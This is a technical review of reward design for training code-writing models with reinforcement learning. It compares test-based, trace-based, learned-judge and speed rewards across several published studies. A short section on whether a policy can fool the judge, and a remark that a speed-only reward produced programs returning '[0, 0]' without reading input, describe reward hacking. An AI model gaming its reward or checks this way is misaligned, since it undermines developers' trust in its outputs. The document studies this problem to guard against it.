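|---|---|
| None | 53.9 |
| Rewards for predicting inputs and outputs | 54.6 |
| Worked examples, then rewards for inputs and outputs | 54.9 |
| Worked examples, then rewards for outputs and steps | 57.1 |

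The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both models were trained on worked examples from a stronger model. In that comparison, questions about intermediate steps added 2.2 points. The gain over the model with no earlier stage is 3.2 points, but some of that may come from the extra training. The programs in the first stage were short Python functions that mostly used built-in types, so it is unclear how much the method would help with large projects.

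The labels in both studies are reliable because an interpreter produces them. But these rewards score the model's predictions about a program, and tests still decide whether the programs it writes are correct. Execution traces give the model more to learn from than test results alone, but neither method removes the false positive when the tests miss a bug.

### Training a model to judge correctness

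A learned judge, or reward model, is a neural network that reads a problem and a program and produces a score. The usual training data are pairs of programs for the same problem, one better than the other. If the network gives them scores *r*(better) and *r*(worse), training minimises

−log *σ*(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function *σ* turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the network has ranked the pair correctly. Equal scores give 0.5, and a better program that scores 2 points higher gives 0.88. Training raises the better program's score relative to the other's. In reinforcement learning, the score then replaces the test result or is added to it.

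For *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, DeepSeek-AI (2024) trained a reward model on pass-or-fail test results instead of using those results directly as the reward. It considered the raw signal noisy because some problems had only a few tests, with incomplete coverage. It reported that the reward model gave a more robust signal and generalised better. On its internal LeetCode problems, training with the reward model gave better results than training on the raw signal.

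A learned judge can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on if the errors in those labels are scattered. When one problem's tests miss a bug that the tests for many similar problems catch, the judge can still learn to recognise the bug from those other problems. But if test suites regularly leave out repeated values, the labels will treat programs that mishandle them as correct, and the judge will learn the same mistake.

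*AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) produced the training pairs automatically. It used a language model to write tests for a large set of problems, then ranked sampled programs by how many tests they passed. When a judge trained on these pairs picked the best of 32 programs, average scores rose by about 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 5 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The judge and the test results each also brought improvements when used as rewards in reinforcement learning. These results show that a learned judge can be useful, but not that it should replace tests that are already available.

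Later comparisons have mostly favoured tests. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, CodePRM, which trains its judge on execution results to score intermediate reasoning, averaged 58.7, while GRPO trained on test results averaged 60.9. Wang and colleagues report that VeRPO, their method of reweighting partial credit, also beat training with reward models. Both groups were proposing their own methods, so neither comparison is independent.

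Judges that predict execution results without running the code still make many errors. In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict whether a newly written unit test will run, cover more of the code and catch more artificial bugs. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.69 out of 1. Judging tests differs from judging solutions, but the result shows how much accuracy a developer may lose by not running the code.

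### Whether a policy can fool the judge

The main objection to learned judges is that they only approximate correctness, so a policy trained to raise the judge's score can learn to write incorrect programs that score well. For this reason, DeepSeek-AI avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks in DeepSeek-R1, less than a year after preferring one for code. Wang and colleagues also object that a learned judge requires running a second model, whereas VeRPO needs no extra GPU memory.

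One reply is that policies can exploit tests as well as judges. If the reward requires a program to pass the tests and satisfy the judge, a policy has to exploit both to get an incorrect program rewarded. This protection is weaker when the judge learned from the same tests, because it may miss the same errors. It is also unavailable for problems without tests, where a judge would be most valuable.

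Another option is to use the judge only to choose among finished programs, as in AceCoder's test with 32 samples. This can still select a program that the judge wrongly scores highly, but the mistake doesn't change the policy. Reinforcement learning makes every such program more likely, and the error can grow over thousands of updates.

### Coverage, cost and errors

| Signal | What it covers | Main costs | Typical errors |
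|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every valid input, as far as the specification goes | Writing specifications and running the verifier on each attempt | Accepts wrong programs if the specification is weak; rejects correct ones without enough hints |
| Execution trace | The inputs that were run | Recording values and sampling extra answers | Rewards accurate predictions, which may not lead to correct programs |
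| Learned judge | Any program, even without tests | Training a second model and running it on each attempt | Accepts programs that resemble correct ones, and the policy can learn to produce them |

Trace prediction is the easiest of these to add for a developer who already has good tests, because it needs no specifications or second model. Proofs give a stronger guarantee, but only when someone can state the code's purpose precisely in a formal language. A learned judge makes most sense when tests are scarce, but its mistakes are also hardest to detect then.

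A complete proof of correctness usually doesn't cover speed. Dafny requires evidence that a loop ends, but a program can still take five billion comparisons to finish. The slow and fast programs for the two-largest-numbers problem can satisfy the same specification, and a proof-based reward would then score them equally.

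## Experiments on how to score code that is correct but slow

A reward that penalises slow code needs a definition of "slow". On a list of 100,000 integers, a one-line sort finds the two largest numbers in a few hundredths of a second. Another correct program is faster, and a third takes minutes. The sort is therefore slow compared with the second program, very fast compared with the third, and well within a three-second limit.

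### Slow compared with what?

A fixed time limit is the easiest standard to apply, but the same limit can be loose for one problem and impossible to meet for another. A program that exceeds the limit on one machine may also pass on a faster one.

For contest problems, a developer can set a separate speed standard for each problem by timing the solutions that people have submitted and requiring a new program to rank in, say, the fastest half. Few tasks outside contests come with a hundred human solutions. If nearly all the contestants used the same algorithm, the ranking depends on small details of the code and random variation in the timing.

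A single reference program is easier to find, but it may not be fast. In *ACECode*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024) started with the most upvoted solution to each problem on the practice site LeetCode and found that some of these favoured readability or low memory use over speed. They therefore timed up to 15 popular solutions per problem and used the fastest as the reference. Some rewards use two reference programs, a plain baseline and an expert version, and measure how much of the gap in running time a new program closes. This measure is unreliable when the gap is small. If the baseline takes 1.00 seconds and the expert version 0.95, a timing error of 0.05 seconds can move a program from no credit to full credit.

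A rollout's speed can also be compared with that of the other rollouts, which GRPO does automatically if the reward is just the running time. This requires no outside program, but the fastest rollout gets a positive advantage even if all eight use the slow method of comparing every pair of numbers. If all eight are copies of the fast program, the advantage goes to whichever copy happened to run fastest.

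### Tests long enough to time

Chambon and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published the most thorough comparison of these choices. They started from the 12,275 problems of CodeContests, whose tests run too briefly to time accurately. Correct human solutions in Python took 0.088 seconds per test on average and finished 95% of the tests within 0.145 seconds. Starting a program and waiting for a processor can add tens of milliseconds, a large part of such a short measurement.

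They model the measured time as

*d*(measured) = *d*(true) × (1 + *ε*₁) + *ε*₂

where *ε*₁ is an error that grows with the running time and *ε*₂ is an error of fixed size. The fixed error does most of the damage on short tests. A random delay of 50 milliseconds can easily reverse the order of two programs that take 60 and 80 milliseconds, but it hardly matters if they take 1.2 and 1.6 seconds. In a simulation with delays of around 100 milliseconds, a time limit picked the faster of two programs on short tests only about 55% of the time, close to guessing. The simulation even allowed the limit to be chosen afterwards to give the best result.

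To get longer tests, they gave a language model each problem and one correct human solution, and had it write small programs that generate inputs. They got the expected outputs by running up to ten correct human solutions on each batch of 15 inputs, and kept a batch only if at least two solutions agreed on every output. To check correctness, they asked for small inputs and edge cases in one round, which produced 430,215 tests. To measure speed, they asked for inputs near the largest size the problem allows in another round, which produced 352,740.

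One filter removed any correctness test on which more than 20% of the correct human solutions ran out of time, because such a test would reject good programs. A separate filter for speed tests allowed up to 90% to run out of time, because these tests are meant to distinguish fast solutions from slow ones.

The resulting dataset, DMC-Optim, has 2,723 problems, but many are still unsuitable for a speed reward because all the correct solutions take about the same time. Chambon and colleagues kept a problem only if the spread of the running times of the human solutions was at least 0.3 times their typical value. At most 3.8% of the problems met this condition with the original tests, compared with about 48% with the new ones. They used 1,000 of the remaining 1,302 problems for training and 302 for evaluation. When they trained on the rejected problems instead, the share of programs that were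 correct and among the fastest 30% fell by more than two-fifths.

Longer tests are not enough if the machine gives unreliable timings. Programs run on the training machines compete with the model for processor time, which caused the large timing errors described earlier. Chambon and colleagues tried to correct the measured times with a formula, but the corrected values predicted the true times worse than a simple average would have. They moved the timing to a separate cluster that isolates each program. Times drifted there too as the load changed, but a linear correction removed most of the drift. This raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh times from 0.54 to 0.96.

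### Three places to put a time constraint

A developer can apply pressure for speed before a program runs, while it runs, or afterwards.

The developer chooses the tests before the run. One version keeps the speed tests that human solutions finish in under two seconds on average. This cutoff allows inputs large enough to expose a bad algorithm but excludes those that are slow for every solution. The program must finish at least 90% of the selected tests in time.

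During the run, the developer sets a time limit for each test. The limit can be the same for every test or based on human solutions. In a version called ranked-worst, the limit is the longest time any of the best human solutions took on that test.

After the run, the developer compares the program's time on each test with the times of human solutions and gives it a percentile. The average of these percentiles determines whether the program was fast enough. Chambon and colleagues tried 17 ways of ranking and kept this one because it was stable. Repeated timing moved a program's score by about 3 percentile points, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

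They first taught Qwen 2.5 7B to write out its reasoning, then trained it with each kind of constraint in runs of 10,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. The main results below all use the collapsed reward, which gives +1 to programs that are correct and fast enough and −1 to all others. "Correct" is pass@1 on the 302 evaluation problems. "Fastest half" counts a program only if it is correct and ranks in the fastest half of the human solutions (about 160 per problem).

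| Where the constraint enters | Setting | Correct | Fastest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Human average under 0.1 s | 46.7 | 20.2 |
| Choice of tests | Human average under 2 s | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Time limit | 2 s on every test | 46.6 | 22.1 |
| Time limit | 0.5 s on every test | 47.3 | 29.4 |
| Time limit | Longest time among the best 80% of human solutions | 45.0 | 29.3 |
| Time limit | Longest time among the best 20% of human solutions | 39.2 | 26.6 |
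| Ranking afterwards | Fastest 80% | 46.2 | 22.9 |
| Ranking afterwards | Fastest 50% | 46.2 | 30.5 |
| Ranking afterwards | Fastest 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 |

How strict the constraint was mattered more than where it was applied. Each method has one setting that reaches about 30% on the fastest-half measure and another that barely improves on training for correctness alone, which scored 20.6% with the same tests. The half-second limit came within two points of the best ranking method and needs no human times. However, it depends on the long tests and isolated machines, and half a second may be wrong for other problems or another language.

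Strictness alone can't explain every score in the table. A limit taken from the best 50% of human solutions scored only 23.6%, below both the looser and the stricter limits.

One full training run with the 7-billion-parameter model occupied 64 GPUs for about a day, so Chambon and colleagues first screened the reward settings without training. They used each setting to score human solutions that had already been timed, and checked whether better solutions earned more. The settings in which reward rose most steadily with quality also tended to produce the fastest code after training, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Other developers could use this check before starting a full run.

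### The reward formulas and their results

Each program yields two yes-or-no results. Let *c* be 1 if it passes the correctness tests and *g* be 1 if it meets the time constraint. The main rewards are then:

- collapsed: +1 if *c* and *g* are both 1, and −1 otherwise
- two-gate: −1 if *c* is 0, an intermediate value if only *c* is 1, and +1 if both are 1
- additive: a weighted sum of *c* and *g*
- speed alone: *g*, whatever the value of *c*

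The paper's description of the graded versions implies an intermediate value of 0. Those versions score correct programs by speed, on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0.5 to 1, and still give wrong programs −1. The next table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B when the constraint is a ranking against human solutions.

| Reward in training | Correct | Fastest half | Fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
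| Correctness only, new tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Collapsed | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |
| Two-gate | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 |
| Two-gate, graded from 0 to 1 | 47.6 | 24.3 | 12.7 |
| Two-gate, graded from 0.5 to 1 | 46.4 | 21.4 | 10.4 |
| Additive | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| Speed alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the headline comparison, the share in the fastest half rises from 18.0% in the first row to 31.3% with the collapsed reward. Better tests account for 2.6 points of that 13.3-point rise, and the reward accounts for the other 10.7. The tests also explain the apparent gain in correctness. The model reached 46.9% with the new tests and no pressure for speed, and 46.2% with the collapsed reward, a small loss that is well within the noise.

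A reward based on the raw average running time of correct programs did little. This reward in effect compares each rollout with the others in its group. With the new tests, it scored at most 21.7% in the fastest half, and correctness fell to 43.1%.

Rewarding speed alone destroyed the policy, presumably because the fastest program is one that returns `[0, 0]` without reading its input. The additive reward still gives such a program partial credit, which would explain why correctness fell by 11 points under that reward.

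The collapsed reward did best on both speed measures, which is surprising because it treats a correct but slow program like one that doesn't work. Its lead over the ungraded two-gate reward is small, at 1.5 points in the fastest-half score. Chambon and colleagues estimate that two single runs have to differ by about two points for the difference to be significant, though this estimate is cautious because some of their scores are averages of several runs. But the collapsed reward also led when the constraint was the choice of tests, by 29.2% to 26.1%, and in both comparisons on a larger model. The graded rewards were clearly worse.

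### Why failing slow code worked

The earlier derivation of a slow program's advantage partly explains this result, and it applies here because Chambon and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation. With the new tests and a reward for correctness only, 53% of the model's programs were wrong, 38% were correct but outside the fastest 30%, and 9% were correct and inside it. In a group with that mix, a reward of 0 gives a slow program an advantage of +0.44, so training would make slow programs more likely, and there are four times as many of them as fast ones. A reward of −1 gives a slow program an advantage of −0.19.

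The mix of programs changes as the model improves, but not enough to reverse this. At the end of the collapsed run, 19% of programs were correct and in the fastest 30%, and 54% were wrong. Slow programs would still have had a positive advantage with any reward above about −0.48. These are averages, and individual problems will differ, but they suggest that giving slow code a neutral reward encouraged it throughout training.

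Chambon and colleagues give another explanation for the weakness of graded rewards. Every small timing error changes a graded reward, whereas a threshold reward changes only if the error crosses the threshold. That probably matters, but it doesn't account for the whole pattern. Moving the graded range from 0–1 to 0.5–1 halves the effect of both timing errors and real speed differences on the reward, yet the fastest-half score fell from 24.3% to 21.4%, almost as low as with training for correctness alone. The higher reward for slow code explains that fall better than timing errors do.

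The collapsed reward still provides no training signal in groups without a fast program, but the effect in this experiment was modest. With the original tests, training skipped 25% of batches because all the advantages were zero. The new tests raised this to 28%, and requiring speed raised it to 32%. Evidently, at least one of the 16 rollouts was fast enough on most problems. When such a program was rewarded, the model learned about correctness as well as speed, since only correct programs could earn +1.

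### When the threshold is out of reach

The same reward did badly when few programs could meet the standard. Limits taken from the best 20% of human solutions lowered correctness to 39.2%. Relative time limits, which were set for each test at a chosen percentile of the human times on that test, were worse. After 5,000 steps, models trained with them solved between 31.0% and 35.5% of the problems, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% for two successful settings at the same point. The researchers stopped the runs early because so many groups had identical rewards.

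This standard is harsher than it looks because it can fail every solution used to set it. Suppose one good human solution takes 1 second on test A and 2 seconds on test B, and another takes 2 seconds on A and 1 second on B. Limits based on the faster time for each test would be 1 second, so both solutions would fail. Ranked-worst limits would be 2 seconds, so both would pass. With about 120 speed tests per problem, a program that is fast overall is likely to miss some of the limits based on the fastest times, and timing errors make it miss more.

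The training algorithm also needed changes. Larger batches improved the share of programs in the fastest 30% by up to 60%, because timing errors average out over more samples. The researchers also discarded rollouts more than 30 steps old, because their times were measured when the cluster was in a different state. The collapsed reward may not produce the same result without the long tests, the isolated timing and these changes.

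### Larger models and other problems

Chambon and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Meta's code model CWM. All the rows below use the new tests, and all the speed rewards rank programs against human solutions. The graded two-gate reward used here sorts correct programs into a few speed bands.

| Model | Reward in training | Correct | Fastest half |
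|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Correctness only | 60.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Collapsed | 55.7 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Two-gate, graded | 59.6 | 36.3 |
| CWM 32B | Correctness only | 71.5 | 35.6 |
| CWM 32B | Collapsed | 70.2 | 50.4 |
| CWM 32B | Two-gate | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| CWM 32B | Additive | 68.3 | 49.9 |

The gains in speed carried over. But the paper bases its claim that correctness is preserved on a comparison with training on the original tests, after which Qwen 2.5 32B scored 54.8%. Compared with training on the new tests, the collapsed reward lowered that model's correctness by 4.3 points. The graded two-gate reward barely lowered correctness, but it scored 3.3 points below the collapsed reward on speed. For this model, the choice between the two rewards depends on how much the user values a working but slow program.

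With CWM, the additive reward nearly matched the collapsed reward. It scored slightly higher in the fastest 30% (31.0% to 30.9%) and the fastest 10% (10.0% to 9.8%), but about two points lower in correctness. The harm it did to the 7-billion-parameter model may therefore depend on how often a policy writes wrong programs to begin with.

LiveCodeBench's tests are too short for time limits to be useful, so Chambon and colleagues compared the total time of passing programs. Excluding draws, CWM's median program after collapsed training was faster than its median program after standard training in 82.9% of comparisons. Correctness fell from 56.4% to 53.9%, but training with the new tests and no speed reward also lowered it, to 55.2%. On the hard problems, correctness fell from 29.8% to 25.8%.

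### What became faster

A faster program may use a better algorithm, like the fast program for the two-largest-numbers problem, or it may only read its input more efficiently. For each problem, Chambon and colleagues took the fastest of 20 programs from CWM after standard training and the fastest of 20 after speed training. They then had another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, classify the difference between the two.

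Among the pairs the judge could classify, the speed-trained model won 47% through faster input and output and 34% through small savings such as tighter loops or fewer temporary lists. Only about 15% involved a mathematical shortcut, a refined or different algorithm, or a better data structure. The judge saw a lower order of growth in 13% of the pairs, for example from replacing a comparison of every pair of items with a single pass. The best human solutions beat the standard model in this way in 22% of pairs.

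The judge picked the faster program only 68% of the time, and the researchers excluded pairs that it rarely got right. Input tricks are easy to spot, so the excluded pairs may contain more algorithmic changes than the figures suggest. Still, most of the speed gained from the reward was measurable in a timed contest, but many users would not notice it. The trained models also tended to drop class wrappers and other structure that slows a program, even when a test system relied on it.

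### ACECode's bonus for speed

The collapsed reward breaks a rule that many designers would take for granted, that every correct program should earn more than every wrong one. ACECode follows the rule. A program that doesn't compile earns −0.5, one that fails a test earns −0.3, and one that passes earns

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × min((*T*(reference) / *T*(program))ᵏ, 1)

where *k* sets how quickly credit falls as a program gets slower. (The paper's wording puts the ratio the other way up, but that would favour slower programs.) With *k* = 1, a program as fast as the reference earns 1, one that takes twice as long earns 0.75, and an extremely slow one still earns slightly more than 0.5.

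Yang and colleagues trained four models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO. On problems that a model solved both before and after training, the trained version's program was faster in 61% to 72% of cases. The typical reduction in running time was small, between 0.5% and 10.9%. Pass@1 also rose for all four models, by between 0.8 and 7.1 percentage points. The scores are consistent with a test set of about 125 problems, which would make the gains between one and nine problems.

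The programs typically ran for about a thousandth of a second. Yang and colleagues reduced timing noise by averaging repeated runs of each program, but tests this short may hide the difference between a good algorithm and a bad one. They also did not use the same training algorithm to train a model for correctness alone, so it is impossible to know how much the speed term contributed. They tested only one shape of reward.

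### RLPF's staircase

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, did train a model for correctness alone as a comparison. Their tasks also differ from contest problems. The model receives a working but unoptimised program and has to rewrite it to run faster, in C, C++, CUDA, Go, Java or Python. Each task comes with an expert version, so the reward can measure progress from the baseline's time *T*_b towards the expert's time *T*_r:

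*E* = (*T*_b − *T*) / (*T*_b − *T*_r), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here *T* is the time of the model's program. A correct program earns *E*, plus 0.16 if it beats the baseline and another 0.10 if it matches the expert version, and never less than 0.15 in total. Programs that fail climb a staircase like CodeRL's:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code found | −0.05 |
| Does not compile | 0 |
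| Crashes | 0.05 |
| Wrong output | 0.10 |
| Correct, no faster than the baseline | 0.15 |
| Correct, halfway to the expert version | 0.66 |
| Correct, matches the expert version | 1.26 |

Every correct program therefore gets a higher reward than any failed one. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert version takes 2 seconds, a correct program that takes 12 seconds gets a reward of 0.15, and one that takes 6 seconds gets 0.66.

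Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 such tasks with GRPO, using eight rollouts per task, and tested it on 306 others. The table gives the share of all test tasks on which the model's program was correct, beat the baseline, and matched the expert version.

| Reward in training | Correct | Beats baseline | Matches expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Correctness only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 |
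| Running time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.7 |
| RLPF | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 |
| RLPF without the baseline bonus | 40.5 | 32.0 | 18.3 |
| RLPF without the expert bonus | 39.9 | 31.1 | 19.6 |
| RLPF without the failure staircase | 39.5 | 31.1 | 19.0 |
| RLPF with GPT-5.4's programs as the reference | 50.3 | 42.8 | 25.5 |

Most of the rise from 11.1% came from more programs compiling, and training for correctness alone produced nearly all of the rise. The effect of the speed reward is clearer among the correct programs, where 37% failed to beat the baseline after training for correctness, compared with 15% after RLPF. When expert versions are scarce, programs from a stronger model seem to be a usable substitute.

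The results in the three rows where part of the reward was removed are hard to take at face value. Every correct program gets at least 0.15, so the bonus for crossing the baseline adds only 0.01 to the reward of a program that barely crosses it. Yet removing this bonus lowered correctness by 14 points. Jing and colleagues say that their results can't establish that each part is necessary.

The test set may explain these swings. Many of its tasks are variants of one another, in families of up to 19. Of the 167 tasks that the RLPF model solved, 141 came from just ten families, so gaining or losing one family can move a score by five points or more. The 15-point lead over correctness training in beating the baseline could also come from a few families. Each reward had only one training run.

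The effect was much smaller on EffiBench-X, a benchmark that shares no tasks with the training set. On problems that both models solved, the RLPF model's programs ran 3.9% faster than the starting model's, and they were faster on 57.9% of those problems. Correctness hardly changed.

### How far the two rules differ

None of these published tests compares RLPF's rule with the collapsed reward. Jing and colleagues tried correctness alone and running time alone, but not a version that scores slow programs as failures. Chambon and colleagues did not try a staircase for failed programs. Like RLPF's rule, their two-gate reward keeps correct programs above wrong ones, and it was usually slower than the collapsed reward.

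The principle leaves open how far above. To compare the rewards, rescale each one so that a program with a wrong answer earns −1 and the fastest kind of program earns +1. The reward for a very slow but correct program then becomes:

| Reward | Very slow but correct |
|---|---|
| Collapsed | −1 |
| RLPF | −0.91 |
| Two-gate | 0 |
| ACECode | +0.23 |
| Two-gate, graded from 0.5 to 1 | +0.5 |
| Correctness only | +1 |

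By this measure, RLPF is much closer to the collapsed reward than to ACECode. For example, a group might contain four wrong outputs, three correct programs no faster than the baseline, and one that matches the expert version. RLPF then gives the slow programs an advantage of −0.11 and the wrong ones −0.16, before any division by the standard deviation, so it discourages both by similar amounts.

When a group contains no fast program, the collapsed reward produces no update, but RLPF still scores slow, correct programs 0.05 above wrong outputs. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so this small gap counts as much as a large one, and the model learns to prefer correct programs even in these groups.

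That should matter most for a weak policy. Qwen3-32B matched the expert version on 5.6% of tasks before training. If the chance were the same on every task, 63% of groups of eight would contain no program that matched the expert version, and a collapsed reward with that version as its threshold would provide no learning signal in those groups. Chambon and colleagues started from models that could already solve many of their problems, so their result doesn't show that the collapsed reward would work for a model that starts out this weak.

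A simple, direct test would be to lower RLPF's minimum reward for correct programs from 0.15 to 0.10 and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. A correct program that doesn't beat the baseline would then score the same as a wrong output. Several runs of each version, on tasks that are not variants of one another, would show whether the 0.05 difference helps.

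## Experiments on what pressure for speed does to correctness

Penalising slow code can change which algorithm a model attempts. Faster algorithms are often harder to write correctly than simple methods, such as comparing every pair of numbers. If the penalty pushes a model towards algorithms that it can't reliably implement, it will write fewer slow but correct programs and more wrong ones.

### Six rewards that differ only in the size of the tests

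Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) looked for this trade-off in *Correctness vs Efficiency* by training separate models on the same problems with different tests. Their team overlaps with that of Chambon and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent. A program earned 1 if it passed every test whose input was shorter than a set limit, and 0 otherwise. Five models had limits of 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million characters. The sixth had no limit, so its programs had to pass every test. A program that earned 1 under one limit would also earn 1 under every smaller limit.

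For the two-largest-numbers problem, a list of a thousand numbers takes about 4,000 characters and a list of 100,000 takes about 600,000. The slow brute-force program handles the shorter list but times out on the longer one. It would therefore earn 1 under limits of up to 100,000 characters, and 0 under the million-character limit or with all the tests. The stricter versions thus penalise the program for being slow, even though the reward has no term for speed.

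The main experiments used CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter code model, in a version that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues trained it in three settings: reasoning and then answering, reasoning with a Python tool, and working as an agent in a terminal. They repeated the reasoning setting with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They then scored every model on LiveCodeBench with the full tests, running each problem's tests from the smallest input to the largest and stopping at the first failure. Each program got one of four labels:

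- correct, if it passed every test
- resource-limit failure, if it ran out of time or memory after passing the smaller tests
- correctness failure, if it gave a wrong answer or crashed within the limits
- format error, if software could not extract a program from the answer

The next table shows the average of three runs in the reasoning setting with the 32-billion-parameter model. The failure rates are for hard problems only.

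| Tests in training | Resource-limit failures | Correctness failures | Solved, all difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs under 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% | 61.7% |
| All tests | 8.7% | 49.0% | 61.6% |

Stricter tests halved time and memory failures on hard problems, but wrong answers and crashes rose by more than those failures fell. The combined failure rate went from 54.8% to 57.7%. Zheng and colleagues describe the solve rate on these problems as nearly unchanged. A small loss is possible, but the rate of wrong answers and crashes under the stricter tests varied by about three percentage points between runs.

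The size of the test inputs mattered more than the number of tests. The original CodeContests has more tests per problem than CodeContests+, the dataset used here, but few of them are large. A model trained on the original set exceeded resource limits on 28.9% of its attempts at hard problems, compared with 15.8% after training on CodeContests+.

### What the flat solve rate hides

Suppose stricter training moves a share *m* of a model's attempts at a problem from brute force to a faster algorithm. If brute force passes the full tests with probability *b* and the faster algorithm passes with probability *a*, the solve rate changes by

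*m*(*a* − *b*)

On hard problems, *b* is usually small because brute force times out. A flat solve rate therefore suggests that *a* is small too. The model has learned to attempt the right kind of algorithm, but it rarely gets the details right.

Let *c* be the probability that brute force would give the right answers if it had enough time. The share of attempts that are correct, regardless of speed, changes by *m*(*a* − *c*), which is a loss whenever *c* is larger than *a*. The solve rate doesn't show this loss because it counts both timeouts and wrong answers as failures, but a user who could wait ten minutes for an answer would notice the difference.

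In one published example, the task is to find where a set of horizontal bars comes to rest after falling through a grid. The model trained on the smallest inputs first tried a shortcut, found that this gave the wrong output for the sample, and switched to simulating the fall step by step. All five of its attempts passed the full tests. The model trained on all the tests used more sophisticated data structures, and all five of its attempts gave wrong answers. Brute force was fast enough in this case, but training on all the tests had made the model less likely to use it.

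A program that times out may also contain a bug that the time limit hides. To check, Zheng and colleagues reran the resource-limit failures with 100 times the original time. Between 16% and 40% of them then passed every test, depending on the setting and the training tests. Multiplying these shares by the number of failures gives the approximate number of slow but working programs:

| Setting | Trained on inputs under 100 characters | Trained on all tests |
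|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 57 of 153 | 36 of 104 |
| Python tool | 31 of 140 | 32 of 89 |
| Agent | 37 of 139 | 19 of 69 |

By this count, stricter training removed about 20 working programs in two of the settings and none in the third. The true loss may be larger, because around half of the rerun programs still didn't finish. Zheng and colleagues had a language model judge the unfinished programs and those that ran out of memory, and reviewed disagreements between its verdicts by hand. Based on the reruns and these judgements, between 5% and 32% of the resource-limit failures turned out to be bugs. Correcting the labels shifted all the models slightly towards correctness failures but did not change their order.

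### Only near the limit of what the model can do

The trade-off appeared only on hard problems with the 32-billion-parameter model, but already on medium ones with the 7-billion-parameter model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends on how close a problem is to the limit of the model's ability, not on the problem's difficulty label.

This agrees with the formula. On an easy problem, a model can write both the simple method and the fast one correctly, so *a* and *c* are both high and switching methods reduces correctness little. On a problem near the limit of its ability, the model may manage only the simple one. The pattern also fits the result from Chambon and colleagues, whose speed reward reduced CWM's correctness more on LiveCodeBench's hard problems than overall.

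Partial credit did not remove the trade-off. Zheng and colleagues gave a program one-sixth of the reward for each of the six limits it met, so a brute-force program earned some reward and a fast, correct one earned 1. This reward equals the average of the six pass-or-fail rewards. The resulting model's mix of failures fell on the same curve as the others, and its solve rate did not improve. A smoother version, based on the size of the smallest failed test, did slightly worse.

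Training the model with feedback on its failures was more promising. The model received some of its own failed programs, each with a summary of how it had failed, and tried again. In the reasoning setting, this lowered both kinds of failure. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 62.6% of all LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 61.5% after ordinary training and 61.2% with the same number of extra attempts but no failed code. But on hard problems, the extra attempts alone worked about as well (30.8%, against 30.9% with the failed code). The gains in other settings were smaller and less consistent, and Zheng and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

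### Moving along the trade-off after training

A trained model is a long list of numbers, its weights. Because the models in each setting started from the same weights and differed only in their tests, subtracting one from another gives a direction that corresponds roughly to stricter or looser tests. Zheng and colleagues combined the two ends as

*θ*(*α*) = (1 − *α*) *θ*(loose) + *α* *θ*(strict)

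where *θ* stands for the weights. At *α* = 0 this is the model trained on small inputs, and at *α* = 1 it is the model trained on all the tests. Values in between gave models with intermediate failure rates, with no further training. Values above 1 continued the pattern, producing fewer resource-limit failures and more wrong answers than any of the trained models. In the tool setting, the solve rate stayed nearly flat for *α* between −0.5 and 1.5. At more extreme values it fell, mostly because the models ran out of space before finishing their answers.

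At *α* = 2, the new model's programs were 1.14 times faster than the strict model's (95% interval 1.04 to 1.27) on the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved. On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, they were 1.30 times faster. A language model classified 48% of the clear improvements as coming from a better algorithm or data structure, and 33% as coming from faster input and output or other small savings. Chambon and colleagues found a much smaller algorithmic share, but they used a different judge and different categories, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

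The 1.14 figure excludes every problem that the strict model solved but the new model got wrong. Also, *α* = 2 is outside the range where the solve rate stayed flat. The method is therefore an easy way to get faster programs for problems that a model already solves reliably, but it doesn't avoid the trade-off between speed and correctness.

It also shows that the solve rate can stay constant while the set of solved problems changes greatly. Of the hard problems, 24% were solvable at every value of *α*, 29% at none, and 47% only at some. Sampling from five of these models instead of one raised pass@250 on hard problems by 3.3%, although the researchers chose the five using the same problems. A developer who can run many candidates might gain more from combining a strict model with a loose one than from finding the best single level of strictness.

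### Afterburner: more fast programs and more very slow ones

*Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) rewards its model directly for speed. The model receives a problem, an existing program and the program's measured performance, and tries to write a better version. A sandbox runs the new program, and the better of the two goes into the next round.

The reward is a weighted sum:

*R* = 0.2 *R*(format) + 0.5 *R*(correct) + 0.3 *R*(efficiency)

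The format term is +1 or −1. The correctness term compares the new program with the old one. It is 1 for repairing a failing program, 0.5 for keeping a working one correct, −0.5 for failing to repair one, and −1 for breaking one. The efficiency term is tanh((*E*(old) − *E*(new)) / *E*(old)), where *E* is the running time, the memory use or a combination of both. The function tanh keeps the term between −1 and 1. If the old program works and the answer has the right format, the total comes to:

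| New program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.30 |
| Correct, many times slower | 0.15 |
| Correct, twice as slow | 0.22 |
| Correct, same speed | 0.45 |
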